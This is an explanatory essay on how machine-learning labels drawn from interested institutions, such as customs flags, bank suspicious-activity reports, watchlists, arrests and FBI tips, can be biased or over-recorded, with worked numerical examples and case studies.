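# Training Labels Written by Interested Institutions: Tips, Watchlists and Arrest Records as Data for AI

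## Training labels and the people who write them

A training label is the answer recorded for each past case in the data a machine-learning model learns from, for example that a payment was fraudulent or that a released prisoner reoffended. Governments and companies train models on these labels to estimate who will commit another crime, launder money, abuse a child or fail to repay a loan (examples from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, 2024). The labels often come from the files of an institution that has a stake in them. A police force, for instance, benefits from finding suspects, and a border agency takes the blame if it lets one through.

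Tips, watchlists and arrest records illustrate the problem. A tip is a report from a member of the public, a business or an informant that someone or something looks suspicious. It can become a label once an agency logs it. A watchlist is a register of people an agency treats as possible threats, usually after an official nominates them. An arrest record documents that police took someone into custody on suspicion of an offence, whatever the courts later decided.

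### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a customs agency wants a model that identifies smugglers, and has a file on 10,000 travellers. The file lists each traveller's features, such as age, route and how they paid for the ticket, and a label: 1 if officers recorded the traveller as a smuggler, 0 if they did not. A training program starts with arbitrary weights on the features and uses them to compute a score for each traveller. A loss function turns the gap between the scores and the labels into a single number. The program then adjusts the weights to make that number smaller, and repeats this until the number stops falling. This is the training stage of supervised learning in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In the deployment stage, the finished model scores new cases that have no label.

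Between the two stages, the makers test the model, usually on a part of the file that they held back. The same officers labelled those cases too, and no step in the procedure checks the labels or the model's output against actual smuggling. If the officers habitually recorded nervous students as smugglers, a model that flags nervous students will do well on the test because it repeats their mistake.

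Machine-learning researchers nevertheless call the labels "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, report that remote sensing has used the term since the 1960s for direct measurements made at ground level, as opposed to readings of an image taken from far away. In machine learning, the term no longer implies measurement. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a purely operational usage, in which ground truth is whatever the labellers labelled, and this convention is coherent but gives up any claim that the labels are true.

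How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) distinguishes labels that already exist in the data as a by-product from labels that developers have to make. Its example of making labels well is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and learned from a public databank to which more than 50,000 structural biologists have contributed since 1971. If someone doubts one of those structures, another laboratory can measure the protein again. The smuggling label is a by-product of casework, and usually nobody can go back and check what was in the suitcase.

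### What was true and what the file holds

The *true state*, which statisticians write as Y\*, is whether a traveller was actually smuggling. The *recorded label*, Y, is what the officers wrote down, and the model learns only from Y. A recorded label used in place of the true state is called a *proxy label*. Common examples are arrests used in place of offending and medical spending used in place of medical need. An arrest record can correctly report an arrest even when the person did not commit the offence.

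Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, argue that training on a proxy involves two models. The measurement model is an assumption about how the proxy, Y, relates to the outcome of interest, Y\*, and the prediction model estimates Y from the features. Developers can test the prediction model on held-out cases, but they can't test the measurement model this way because nobody observed Y\*, and they often leave it unstated. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier methods for combining human and machine decisions and found five that treated Y and Y\* as identical.

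Now suppose that someone could see both for the customs file.

| | Recorded as smuggler | Not recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Not smuggling | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population that is truly positive (here 400 of 10,000, or 4%). The *miss rate*, β, is the share of true positives that the institution records as negative (80 of 400, or 20%). The *false-label rate*, α, is the share of true negatives that it records as positive (480 of 9,600, or 5%). *Label precision* is the share of recorded positives that are truly positive (320 of 800, or 40%).

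It is easy to confuse α with the share of recorded positives that are false. The officers wrongly flag only one innocent traveller in twenty, and yet six in ten of the people they flag are innocent, because there are so many innocent travellers to be wrong about. With π for the base rate, the relation is

precision = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α].

If smuggling were ten times rarer and the officers exactly as careful as before, precision would drop from 40% to about 6%.

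The agency has only the bottom row of the table. Its 800 recorded positives could come from a population with 800 smugglers and officers who made no errors, or from one with 100 smugglers, all of them caught, and 700 false records. A quantity is *identifiable* when the available data and the stated assumptions determine a single value for it. The bottom row alone does not identify the base rate, α or β.

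### Noise, bias, gaps and over-labelling

A label can be wrong or missing for different reasons. The most benign is *random label noise*, as when a clerk hits the wrong key equally often for all sorts of travellers. *Label bias* is error that differs systematically between kinds of people or places. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, give the example of police who concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods and so bias crime data against Black Americans. To study the effect, they flipped a chosen fraction of the favourable labels in a disadvantaged group to unfavourable and left everyone else's labels unchanged. On data about reoffending, that amounts to raising α for one group only.

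Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when a proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, giving the model more information generally improves its predictions of the truth. Under label bias, more information can make those predictions worse even while the model gets better at predicting the proxy.

*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for the people or places an institution chose to examine. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. Only the applicants its loan officers approved left a repayment history. D'Amour could therefore check a model's decision to refuse someone the officers had approved, but not its decision to approve someone they had refused.

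Unlike a lender's data, police data tend not to show which outcomes are missing, because a person whom nobody investigated has no arrest and enters the training set as a zero. Selective examination then becomes part of β. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes how police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a model trained on arrests would send them back to the same streets. A cycle in which a model's predictions direct the search that produces its next training data is called a *feedback loop*.

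*Over-labelling* means recording positives more readily than the evidence supports, so that many recorded positives are false. It raises α and may well lower β, since an officer who flags more people misses fewer true cases. Work on arrests as labels does not always consider this error. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) mention that police can arrest people for crimes they did not commit. To simplify their main analysis, they assume this never happens, though they call the assumption implausible in practice. They study β, which here comes from offenders whom police never arrested.

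One file can have all four problems. Over-labelling may fall evenly on everyone or mostly on one group, which makes it label bias too. Even when it falls evenly, it differs from noise because a second opinion may not correct it. Suppose two careless clerks each independently mislabel 5% of 9,600 innocent travellers, or 480 people. They will both be wrong about roughly 24 people, so a second opinion catches nearly all of the errors. Two officers who work under the same pressure could both mislabel almost all of the same 480 people.

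### An interest is enough

An institution that writes labels can be "adversarial" simply because it is better off with some labels than with others. It need not want the model to fail, as security researchers usually assume an adversary does. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, place what they call strategic noise between random error and sabotage. They cite the fashion chain Zara, which predicted demand for each product partly from store managers' reports. Popular items were scarce, so managers had a reason to misstate the quantities they needed, and there is ample evidence that many did. Presumably they were trying to get stock rather than to make the forecast worse.

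An interested labeller need not be dishonest. A widely used mushroom dataset, based on a field guide, has two labels, edible and poisonous, and species of unknown edibility were labelled poisonous. Högberg and colleagues use the case to show how a labelling choice becomes hidden, since nobody recorded which species these were. The choice was right for anyone planning to eat the mushrooms, but it probably means that some edible species are labelled poisonous. A model trained on the dataset cannot distinguish the species labelled poisonous as a precaution from those known to be poisonous.

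One customs officer might flag every doubtful traveller in good faith, while another flags the same travellers to pad a monthly count. Their files would be identical, and so would the models trained on them, because the training program receives only features and labels, not the officers' motives. Agencies have several reasons to favour positive labels, from budgets to fear of blame, and those reasons matter to anyone who wants to change the behaviour.

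### Where the usual security problems differ

In *strategic classification*, which Hardt and colleagues formalised in 2016, the people being scored do the manipulating. An applicant who has some idea how a lender's model works changes whatever it measures before applying. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical version before relaxing it. In that version, each person weighs the benefit of a favourable decision against the cost of changing their features, and those changes leave the true label the same. If the score is linear and the costs are simple, the lender can correct for the manipulation by raising its cut-off. Suppose applicants find it worthwhile to raise their score by up to 20 points. A lender who wants a cut-off of 600 then sets it at 620. Everyone who would have passed at 600 makes up the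 difference, nobody below 600 can, and the decisions are the same as they would have been without gaming. But the lender had to know that 600 was the right cut-off, and it learned that from unaltered data with honest labels.

*Data poisoning* is closer to the customs case. NIST defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data. In one simple form, label flipping, the adversary supplies wrong labels. The limit to a subset matters because many clean-up methods rely on poisoned examples looking different from the rest. One method that NIST describes discards any example whose addition makes the model less accurate. If officers have flagged nearly every student on a certain route, the record that looks different is that of an innocent student who was labelled correctly. Adding that record lowers accuracy, as measured against the agency's own labels, so the filter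 would discard the true label and keep the false ones.

Such methods need an honest majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why. If half of a dataset is real and the other half has the same shape but lies far away, nothing in the data indicates which half to believe. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) states more generally that once an adversary has corrupted a large fraction of the data, almost every statistical task becomes impossible, even with unlimited computing power.

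The customs file's overall accuracy is misleading. Although 9,440 of its 10,000 labels are correct, 480 of the 800 recorded positives are false. If officers flag every student on the route, the file contains no correct label for any innocent student there.

Several interested labellers may be less of a problem than one, because they can counteract each other. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) describes a 2012 model in which several agents label the same points, and each may misreport to move the classifier towards its own view. Chen and colleagues discuss the simplest case of this sort, in which every source reports one number, the mechanism takes the median, and each source wants the result close to its own true number. A source whose number is above the median gains nothing by overstating it, because the median stays the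 same, and understating it can only move the result further away. This protection depends on there being other sources, because an agency that supplies all the numbers also determines the median. It also depends on each source wanting an accurate answer for its own case, which is not true of an agency that simply wants more positives.

Charikar and colleagues offer a way to learn from data even when most of it is bad. An algorithm can often produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of them close to the truth, and a small number of verified data points is then enough to choose between them. This works only if some of the unverified data is good. For agency records, the verified data would be a *trusted sample*, a small set of cases whose true state has been checked by someone with no stake in the result. For the customs file, an outsider would open the suitcases of some travellers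 whom the officers stopped and some whom they waved through.

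## Why agencies record too many suspects

A customs officer who is unsure about a traveller can make two mistakes, and the consequences for the officer are rarely equal. If the officer lets a smuggler through and the drugs turn up later, the officer may be named in an inquiry. Flagging an innocent traveller takes only a few minutes of the officer's time, even though the traveller loses an afternoon.

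### Where the cut-off falls

Let M be what a miss costs the officer, F what a false flag costs the officer, and p the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the traveller is smuggling. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the officer pays F only if the traveller is innocent. Waving the traveller through has an expected cost of pM. The officer does better by flagging when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

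p > F / (F + M).

With M = 99 and F = 1, the cut-off is 1%. An officer who follows this rule will flag someone who is 98% likely to be innocent, without being careless or dishonest.

But F covers only the officer's own losses. Suppose a flag also does 10 units of harm to an innocent traveller, through missed connections and searches. Counting both people's losses gives F = 11 and a cut-off of 11/110, or 10%. The officer therefore over-labels travellers whose chance of being smugglers is between 1% and 10%. For example, if 1,000 travellers each have a 5% chance, flagging them all gives the officer a loss of 950 units, while waving them through gives a loss of 50 × 99 = 4,950, so the officer flags them. Including the travellers' harm raises the loss from flagging to 10,450 units, which makes it the worse choice. The officer's decision adds 1,000 recorded positives to the file, of which about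 50 are true.

An agency could reply that M is also too small, since the public may lose far more than the officer does when a smuggler gets through. If a miss really does 1,089 units of harm, the cut-off that counts everybody's losses is back at 1%. This may well be right for bombs on aircraft, but it justifies only the decision to flag someone, not the use of that flag as a label. A 2% chance can be a good reason to open a suitcase, but a model can't distinguish a flag raised for that reason from a confirmed case, as with the mushrooms labelled poisonous out of caution.

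### Fines for missed reports

Economists have analyzed this problem most fully for banks, which must report suspected money laundering. In the United States, banks file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Takáts (2006) built the first formal model of this arrangement in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*.

In the model, a bank that monitors a transfer sees an imperfect signal, high or low, of whether it is laundering. The bank then files a report or doesn't. It can't pass on the signal itself, so the government sees only whether there is a report, and decides on that basis how hard to investigate. If investigators prove laundering and the bank had not reported the transfer, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting a legal transfer except the cost of the paperwork. So the bank keeps quiet about a low-signal transfer only while

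q × I × fine < c,

where q is the chance that a low-signal transfer is laundering after all, I is the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, and c is the cost of filing.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens as the fine goes up. Out of 10,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank sees a high signal on 90 laundering transfers and 990 legal ones, and a low signal on 10 laundering transfers and 8,910 legal ones. Each report costs $100 to file, and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. If monitoring is free, any fine between $12,000 and $892,000 makes the bank report only the high-signal transfers. The government gets 1,080 reports, and one in twelve is laundering. Above $892,000, the bank is better off reporting everything. The government then gets 10,000 reports, of which one in a hundred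 is laundering, the same rate it knew before the bank filed any reports.

When a bank cries wolf by reporting every transaction, its reports, used as labels, have a miss rate of zero and a false-label rate of 100%. Takáts shows that the government then prosecutes the same share of laundering as it would if the bank reported nothing, and that society is worse off than with no fines, because someone still has to do the monitoring and paperwork.

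There may also be no fine that works. With these numbers, if monitoring a transfer costs more than about eight times as much as reporting it, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor is also large enough to make it report everything. The same fine is a stronger threat when the government investigates harder. If the government uncovered 50% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the upper limit on the fine would fall from $892,000 to $178,400. Takáts therefore concludes that fines should go down as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more and the bank will need less of a threat.

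Takáts points out that American fines rose in the decade before the paper (AmSouth Bank paid $50 million) and that banks filed more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell and estimates of its volume stayed stable. This fits the model, although prosecutions can fall for other reasons. The model also assumes that investigators see only whether a bank filed. Real reports include a written account of the suspicion, so an investigator can often distinguish a bank that suspects a crime from one that is just being cautious. But a developer who uses only the fact that a bank filed as the label discards that account and makes Takáts's assumption true.

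The best evidence against crying wolf comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in filings at banks after an inspection with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Perhaps the pressure on Italian banks was still too low to lower the quality of their reports, and the inspections made them look harder. A rising number of reports alone doesn't show that banks are crying wolf.

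### How many reports anyone uses

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). No official figure exists for the share that proved useful. The congressional watchdog GAO found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful.

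People instead quote a figure from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, which studied some 640,000 reports from 2017 and found that about 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks pay for this filing and would like to do less of it, so the institute also has an interest in the result. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) used the figure in a letter to FinCEN that complained of "defensive reporting". In the same letter, the committee cited an official figure of 5.4% from GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), but that is the share of currency transaction reports that agencies looked at between 2014 and 2023. Banks must file those for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything.

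FinCEN prefers to measure how many investigations use its data. Criminal investigators at the tax authority, the IRS, searched that data in 94% of their cases in 2025, and 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a bank filing of some kind. These figures are compatible with the 4%. In the invented example, a bank that reports all 10,000 transfers has a report on file for every laundering case, but 99% of its reports are about legal transfers. FinCEN's director seems to accept that there is a problem. Gacki (2026), in *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*, told Congress that banks should not be spending money to report activity "of little to no value to law enforcement". Regulators have also proposed concentrating enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

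Dutch figures are more detailed. Banks and other firms sent in over 3 million reports of unusual transactions in 2025, and the agency that receives them declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026). That ratio of about 3% understates the precision of the firms' own suspicions, because 60% of the reports came from fixed rules, such as one that covers every credit card payment above €15,000. The other 40% came from somebody's judgement, and they supplied more than 80% of the transactions declared suspicious. Dividing suspicious transactions by reports gives very roughly 7% for reports based on judgement and under 1% for those based on rules, so the firms' suspicions do contain information. The division is rough partly because a transaction declared suspicious in one year may have been reported in an earlier one.

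It is harder to say how much information the reports contain, because "declared suspicious" is itself a recorded label. About half of the transactions (47,047 of 92,043) came from matching reports against people already under investigation, so in those cases one agency's positive label was based on another's.

The Dutch review also shows how labels can change when the behaviour they describe has not. Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023 and over 420,000 in 2024, because the central bank had instructed them to report all forms of fraud, retrospectively if necessary. In 2025 the number was around 191,000. A money transfer firm added two countries to its high-risk list and then had to report all its past transactions connected with them. A model trained on those reports could easily learn that sending money to either country is suspicious, even though the firm filed them only because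 it had changed its list.

German prosecutors sent the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU) 41,743 notices about the outcome of cases, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. About 96% concerned cases that prosecutors had dropped, and 1,669 concerned indictments, judgments or other court decisions. Prosecutors drop cases for lack of proof as well as for lack of guilt, so the remaining 4% doesn't measure the precision of the suspicious transaction reports.

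### Rewards for the record itself

So far the labeller has only been avoiding blame. Some labellers also gain from the positive record directly. Let R be a reward for each flag, whether or not the flag is correct. The cut-off becomes

p > (F − R) / (F + M),

and for the customs officer, with F = 1, a reward of a single unit brings it down to zero. The officer now gains by flagging everybody.

An arrest target is a reward of this kind, but its size varies between officers. R is large for an officer who is two arrests short on the 28th of the month and may be zero for a colleague who has already reached the target. The same scuffle outside a bar could then end in an arrest record or a warning depending on the date, which a developer is unlikely to think of including as a feature.

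The need for revenue can also lead a whole department to record too many suspects. Under civil asset forfeiture, American police seize property that they connect with a crime, and states differ in how much of the proceeds the police may keep. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) used differences in these rules and in local budget deficits to estimate how the need for revenue affects policing. In its national sample, income from fines and forfeitures rose faster with drug arrests than with arrests for violent crime. It also found that arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution rose with the local deficit where officials could more easily keep the proceeds, as did the related seizures of property. This pattern is hard to explain by a recession increasing both deficits and drug use, since there is no clear reason that effect would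 depend on who keeps the proceeds.

The additional people arrested may have been guilty. Police who need money may search Black and Hispanic people more and find real drugs on them, in which case the miss rate falls for those groups and the false-label rate doesn't change. If police are instead making weaker arrests, the false-label rate rises. Both would be label bias, since the error rates would differ by race, but only weaker arrests would be over-labelling, and we can't tell from arrest counts which is happening.

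Rewarding informants only when they are right can still encourage weak tips, because they often lose almost nothing by being wrong. FinCEN, for instance, is preparing to pay whistleblowers only if their tips lead to a successful enforcement action. If writing a tip takes an hour and the award is worth a thousand hours' pay, it makes sense to send in any suspicion with more than a 0.1% chance of being correct.

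When a defendant offers names in return for a lighter sentence, the investigator who asked for the names may also decide whether the information was any good. The reward then depends on the label the investigator records, not on whether that label is correct. A false name that the investigator believes can reduce the sentence as much as a true one.

### Claims of listing as punishment

Several American Muslims have alleged that FBI agents used the No Fly List, the government's register of people it bars from commercial flights, to punish or pressure people who refused to become informants.

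Yonas Fikre, a US citizen who lived in Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. By his account, FBI agents at the American embassy there questioned him about a mosque he had attended in Portland and threatened to keep him on the No Fly List unless he agreed to inform on fellow Muslims. He sued. The government later took him off the list and argued that this ended the case. A district court agreed, but the appeals court did not, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *FBI v. Fikre* (2024).

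The Court ruled unanimously that Fikre could continue his suit. The government had promised not to put him back on the list based on "currently available information", but the justices thought this did not show that it wouldn't happen again, as Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*. They did not decide whether his claims were true, and Justice Neil Gorsuch called them "as-yet uncontested allegations" in a passage that National Review quotes. Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre* reports that in August 2025 another appeals court relied on the ruling to revive a former airman's challenge to his own listing.

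Muhammad Tanvir and two other Muslim men similarly alleged that agents had put or kept them on the list because they refused to inform on their communities. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on religious freedom allows people to sue individual officials for money. Lower courts later dismissed the men's claims because the agents had qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. Ahmad Chebli, from Michigan, alleged much the same in a 2021 suit, and the government took him off the list soon after he filed it.

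The customs officer ignored the harm to the person flagged. If the allegations are true, an FBI agent who wants to recruit an informant would rely on that harm, since the threat works only if being listed hurts. Whether the person is dangerous would have little effect on the agent's decision, and a model trained on such entries would partly learn who had refused to become an informant.

No court has found that this happened, and the lawsuits may never settle whether it did. The government doesn't generally disclose its full reasons for listing someone, and it warned in Fikre's case that such suits could force it to reveal classified reasons, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. If the government removes someone from the list without explanation, the label changes from 1 to 0, but nobody outside the government learns which label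 was wrong.

### Pressure to record less

Some institutions are worse off when they record a positive. The best-known example is the New York Police Department, which judged its commanders on crime totals. The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired commanders and described how pressure to show falling crime led officers to downgrade serious offences. In New York, theft of property worth more than $1,000 is generally a felony. An officer who records a stolen $1,200 laptop as worth $900 turns the felony into a misdemeanour, and the precinct reports one fewer serious crime.

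Unlike a reward, a penalty for each positive record raises the cut-off. If the officer incurs a penalty D for recording a serious offence, the cut-off is (F + D)/(F + M). When D is larger than M, the cut-off is above 100% and the officer won't record the offence even when certain that it happened.

Banks can also report too few suspects, because suspicious customers still bring in business. In Takáts's model, a bank neither monitors nor reports if fines are low enough. Takáts adds that people who own or run a small money transfer business may have stronger reasons to ignore suspicious activity than a bank branch manager does. So the same kind of record can contain too few positives in a country with weak enforcement and too many in one with heavy fines.

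A single police department can have both problems if it presses officers to make arrests and commanders to keep serious crime down. Its arrest file will then tend to contain too many positives, and its file of serious offences too few. A developer who assumed that police always exaggerate, and so discounted the positives in both files, would make the serious-offence file less accurate.

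## From a tip to a positive label

A woman calls the FBI to report that a man at her work keeps talking about guns and about getting even with their manager. She may be frightened of him, or want his job, or both. Over the next few weeks, several FBI employees will each decide what to do about her call and record their decision. A developer who trains a model on tips has to pick one of those decisions as the label, and that choice determines what the model learns to predict.

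### Why people send tips

The sociologist Patrick Bergemann's *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019) compares denunciations under the Spanish Inquisition, in seventeenth-century Russia and in Nazi Germany. Where the authorities threatened people or rewarded them for informing, people informed to protect themselves or to collect the reward. Where they did neither, people often informed because of grudges and quarrels, and Germans sent in many petty and false complaints. So an agency that stopped paying informants would still receive insincere tips.

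These regimes punished things that are legal in most countries today, so we can infer little about a modern tip line from their rate of false reports. The findings about motives probably apply better. But a tip motivated by a grudge can still be true. A man's former business partner may want to hurt him and also be the only other person who has seen his second set of accounts.

Tips also depend on whom people find suspicious. The FBI's rulebook gives the example of a marina owner who reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat and asked for charts. According to GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), this is not enough under the rulebook for agents to start looking into the men, but it might be if the men had also asked the owner to circle military bases and nuclear plants on the charts. The rule only limits what agents do after the owner has sent the tip.

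### What happens to the call

The woman's call goes to the FBI's National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia. The FBI told The Washington Times (2024) that the center received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day. The call then passes through up to five steps.

| Step | What someone decides | What the FBI records |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | How to summarise the call | A tip in the Threat Intake Processing System (TIPS) |
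| Triage | Whether the tip is worth passing on | A referral, or no further action |
| Field office review | Whether to look into it | An incident in a second database, Guardian, either closed or opened as an assessment |
| Assessment | Whether there may be a crime or threat | Closure, renewal or conversion to an investigation |
| Investigation | Whether the evidence supports a case | Charges, or closure |

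An assessment is a preliminary inquiry. To open one, agents need an authorised purpose but not "particular factual predication". The rulebook describes this standard as less than "information or allegation". Agents can then watch the man in public places, ask informants about him, and seek a grand jury subpoena for the subscriber details of his phone or email account. A supervisor reviews the assessment every 30 days. An investigation requires some allegation or fact that points to a crime or a threat, and allows more intrusive methods such as undercover operations. An investigation can also lead an agent to nominate the man for a watchlist.

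The tip stays on file even if nothing comes of it, because the centre keeps every tip it receives in TIPS, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a branch of the Justice Department. An older review by the department's inspector general (OIG) found that Guardian also kept records of incidents in which the FBI had found no definite link to terrorism, for their intelligence value. If the woman's brother calls a month later to repeat her story, an examiner may find two tips about the same man that seem to corroborate each other, although both came from her account.

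### The positive comes before the check

Since 2019, the FBI has used a model to score tips. The Department of Justice listed it in its 2023 inventory of AI uses as "Complaint lead value probability". The model uses the synopsis of a call or the text of an electronic tip to estimate the probability that the tip has "lead value". The inventory's examples of lead value are a referral to a partner agency, the drafting of a Guardian record and a threat to life.

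An earlier Department of Justice inventory described the training data only as "agency generated". The 2023 version describes them as historical data generated by the people who reviewed complaints in TIPS. Cynthia Kaiser, an FBI official, similarly told FedScoop that the model learned from the expertise of people who had taken tips for years and knew what to flag.

The positive label therefore seems to come from triage, before an agent has checked anything. If an agent visits the workplace two weeks later and finds that the woman invented the story, a supervisor closes the assessment. The label is still correct, because it records only that an examiner passed the tip on. The FBI may feed the results of later steps back into the training data, but neither inventory describes this.

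In the terms used for the customs file, the recorded label Y is "an examiner forwarded this tip" and the true state Y\* is "this person is a threat". A well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that examiners forwarded nine in ten past tips with that score. The share of those tips that were true could be far lower.

Lead value also combines very different situations. For its work on such tips, the Bureau of Justice Assistance defines a threat to life as an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to anyone, including people who threaten to kill themselves. A suicidal teenager and a suspected bomber could both count as positives. That makes sense for a tip line, since both need a fast response, but it would be a mistake to reuse the score as a measure of how dangerous someone is.

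The FBI can reasonably reply that it needs the model only to sort a queue. Nobody knows on the day of the call whether the man is a threat, and the judgement of experienced examiners may be the best guide available. MeriTalk reports that another FBI official, Jacqueline Maguire, said analysts can also use AI to flag tips that colleagues seem to have handled differently from similar ones. This should help when a tired examiner closes a tip that others would have passed on. It won't correct a habit that most examiners share, just as a filter for unusual records couldn't help the students in the customs file.

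### Who reads the low-scoring tips

FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* describes internal emails that the outlet obtained through a public records request. In September 2019, an FBI computer specialist wrote about two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". The workflow's algorithms came from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. The specialist expected them to save work on "junk tips" but warned colleagues not to expect that "the algorithm will catch everything". The specialist added that there would "undoubtedly be cases like this" once the system went live.

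The FBI blacked out how reviewers had marked the two tips, so we can't tell how serious these mistakes would have been. The specialist stressed that the sample was very small. The email shows that the FBI knew of the risk before it relied on the scores, but there is no error rate in the email.

Maguire later said that "we continue to have a human assess every tip". This may be compatible with the email, because the specialist expected to save work by "not having to do multiple reviews". Perhaps one person reads every tip and the score determines whether a second person does. Official descriptions differ on whether the model or a person processes a tip first. The earlier inventory describes a queue in which people review the highest-scoring tips first, whereas Kaiser said that the model processes tips after a person has looked at them.

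Social media posts are an exception. According to the 2023 inventory, the FBI receives too many to review, so only posts that score above a threshold go forward. Unless someone reads the rest elsewhere, either those posts don't count as tips or some tips are never assessed by a person. A threatening post that scores just below the threshold would then have no label, or would enter the next training set as an unchecked negative.

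More recent official information includes little about accuracy. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory, posted in January 2026, lists 50 AI uses at the FBI. A Brookings Institution researcher called the entries "quite vague" in FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). By August the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to its chief AI officer in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). A spokesperson said the additional uses would appear in the next annual inventory.

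Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) quotes a May 2026 opinion article in which Patel, the FBI's director, wrote that every tip to the bureau's tip line receives a lead value, and that AI now transcribes calls, drafts summaries of them and compares them with other threats on file. If the scoring model still uses the synopsis, as it did in 2023, it now sometimes scores text that another model wrote. A summary that changes "he talks about getting even" to "he threatened the manager" could raise the tip's score before any examiner has formed a view.

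### One day of tips

A hypothetical example shows how caution affects these labels. The FBI's average of 4,300 tips a day is real, but the other figures are invented. Suppose 1% of the tips, or 43, concern a real threat. Selective examiners pass on 90% of the real threats and 5% of the other tips. Cautious examiners, who worry about being named in an inquiry, pass on 98% of the real threats and 20% of the other tips.

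| | Selective examiners | Cautious examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats passed on | 39 | 42 |
| Other tips passed on | 213 | 851 |
| Total passed on | 252 | 893 |
| Label precision | 15% | 5% |

Most positive labels are false even for the selective examiners, as they were for the customs officers. Each day, the cautious examiners find three more threats and pass on 638 more tips that involve no threat. If one of the three threats is a school shooting, the extra tips may well be worth passing on, but 851 of the cautious examiners' 893 positive labels are false.

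How badly this misleads a model depends on which tips those 851 are. If examiners chose them roughly at random, the model can still rank real threats higher, since examiners forwarded 98% of the real threats and only 20% of the other tips. The scores would be poor estimates of danger but would put the queue in a sensible order. If the 851 are nearly all of one kind, such as every report of someone photographing a bridge, that kind of tip will score about as high as a real threat. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, raised a similar worry with FedScoop, that the tool might consistently move tips about certain types of people to the front of the line.

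### How often tips hold up

The best available figures come from GAO, which counted about 124,000 FBI assessments of the main type that were opened and finished between 2018 and 2024. The FBI closed 86% of them without opening an investigation. FBI officials explained that many of the leads turn out not to be credible. GAO's report was for official use only, and its findings became public after journalists obtained it (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority*, 2026).

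Closing a case only means that agents didn't find enough to go on, so we can't conclude that 86% of the tips were false. Agents closed 63% of these cases within 60 days, using fairly mild methods. GAO also mentions a 2020 review in which the inspector general found weaknesses in how the FBI had assessed some people who later committed terrorist attacks, so some closed cases were real threats.

The other 14% are not confirmed threats either. The libertarian Cato Institute points out that GAO gives no figures for how many assessments ended in convictions or guilty pleas. These leads came from informants and other agencies as well as the public, and had already passed an earlier screening, so the share of all public tips that lead to an investigation is probably much lower than 14%.

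Conversion rates also vary by the kind of person involved. In sensitive matters, such as those that concern politicians, clergy, journalists or academics, the FBI converted 48% of assessments into investigations, which the Cato Institute finds alarming. The FBI may be too eager to investigate such people. But sensitive assessments also need a legal review and an executive's approval, so weak ones may never start, which would raise the conversion rate too. Under either explanation, a model trained with conversion as the label would treat "involves a politician" as a sign of guilt.

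### Jailhouse informants

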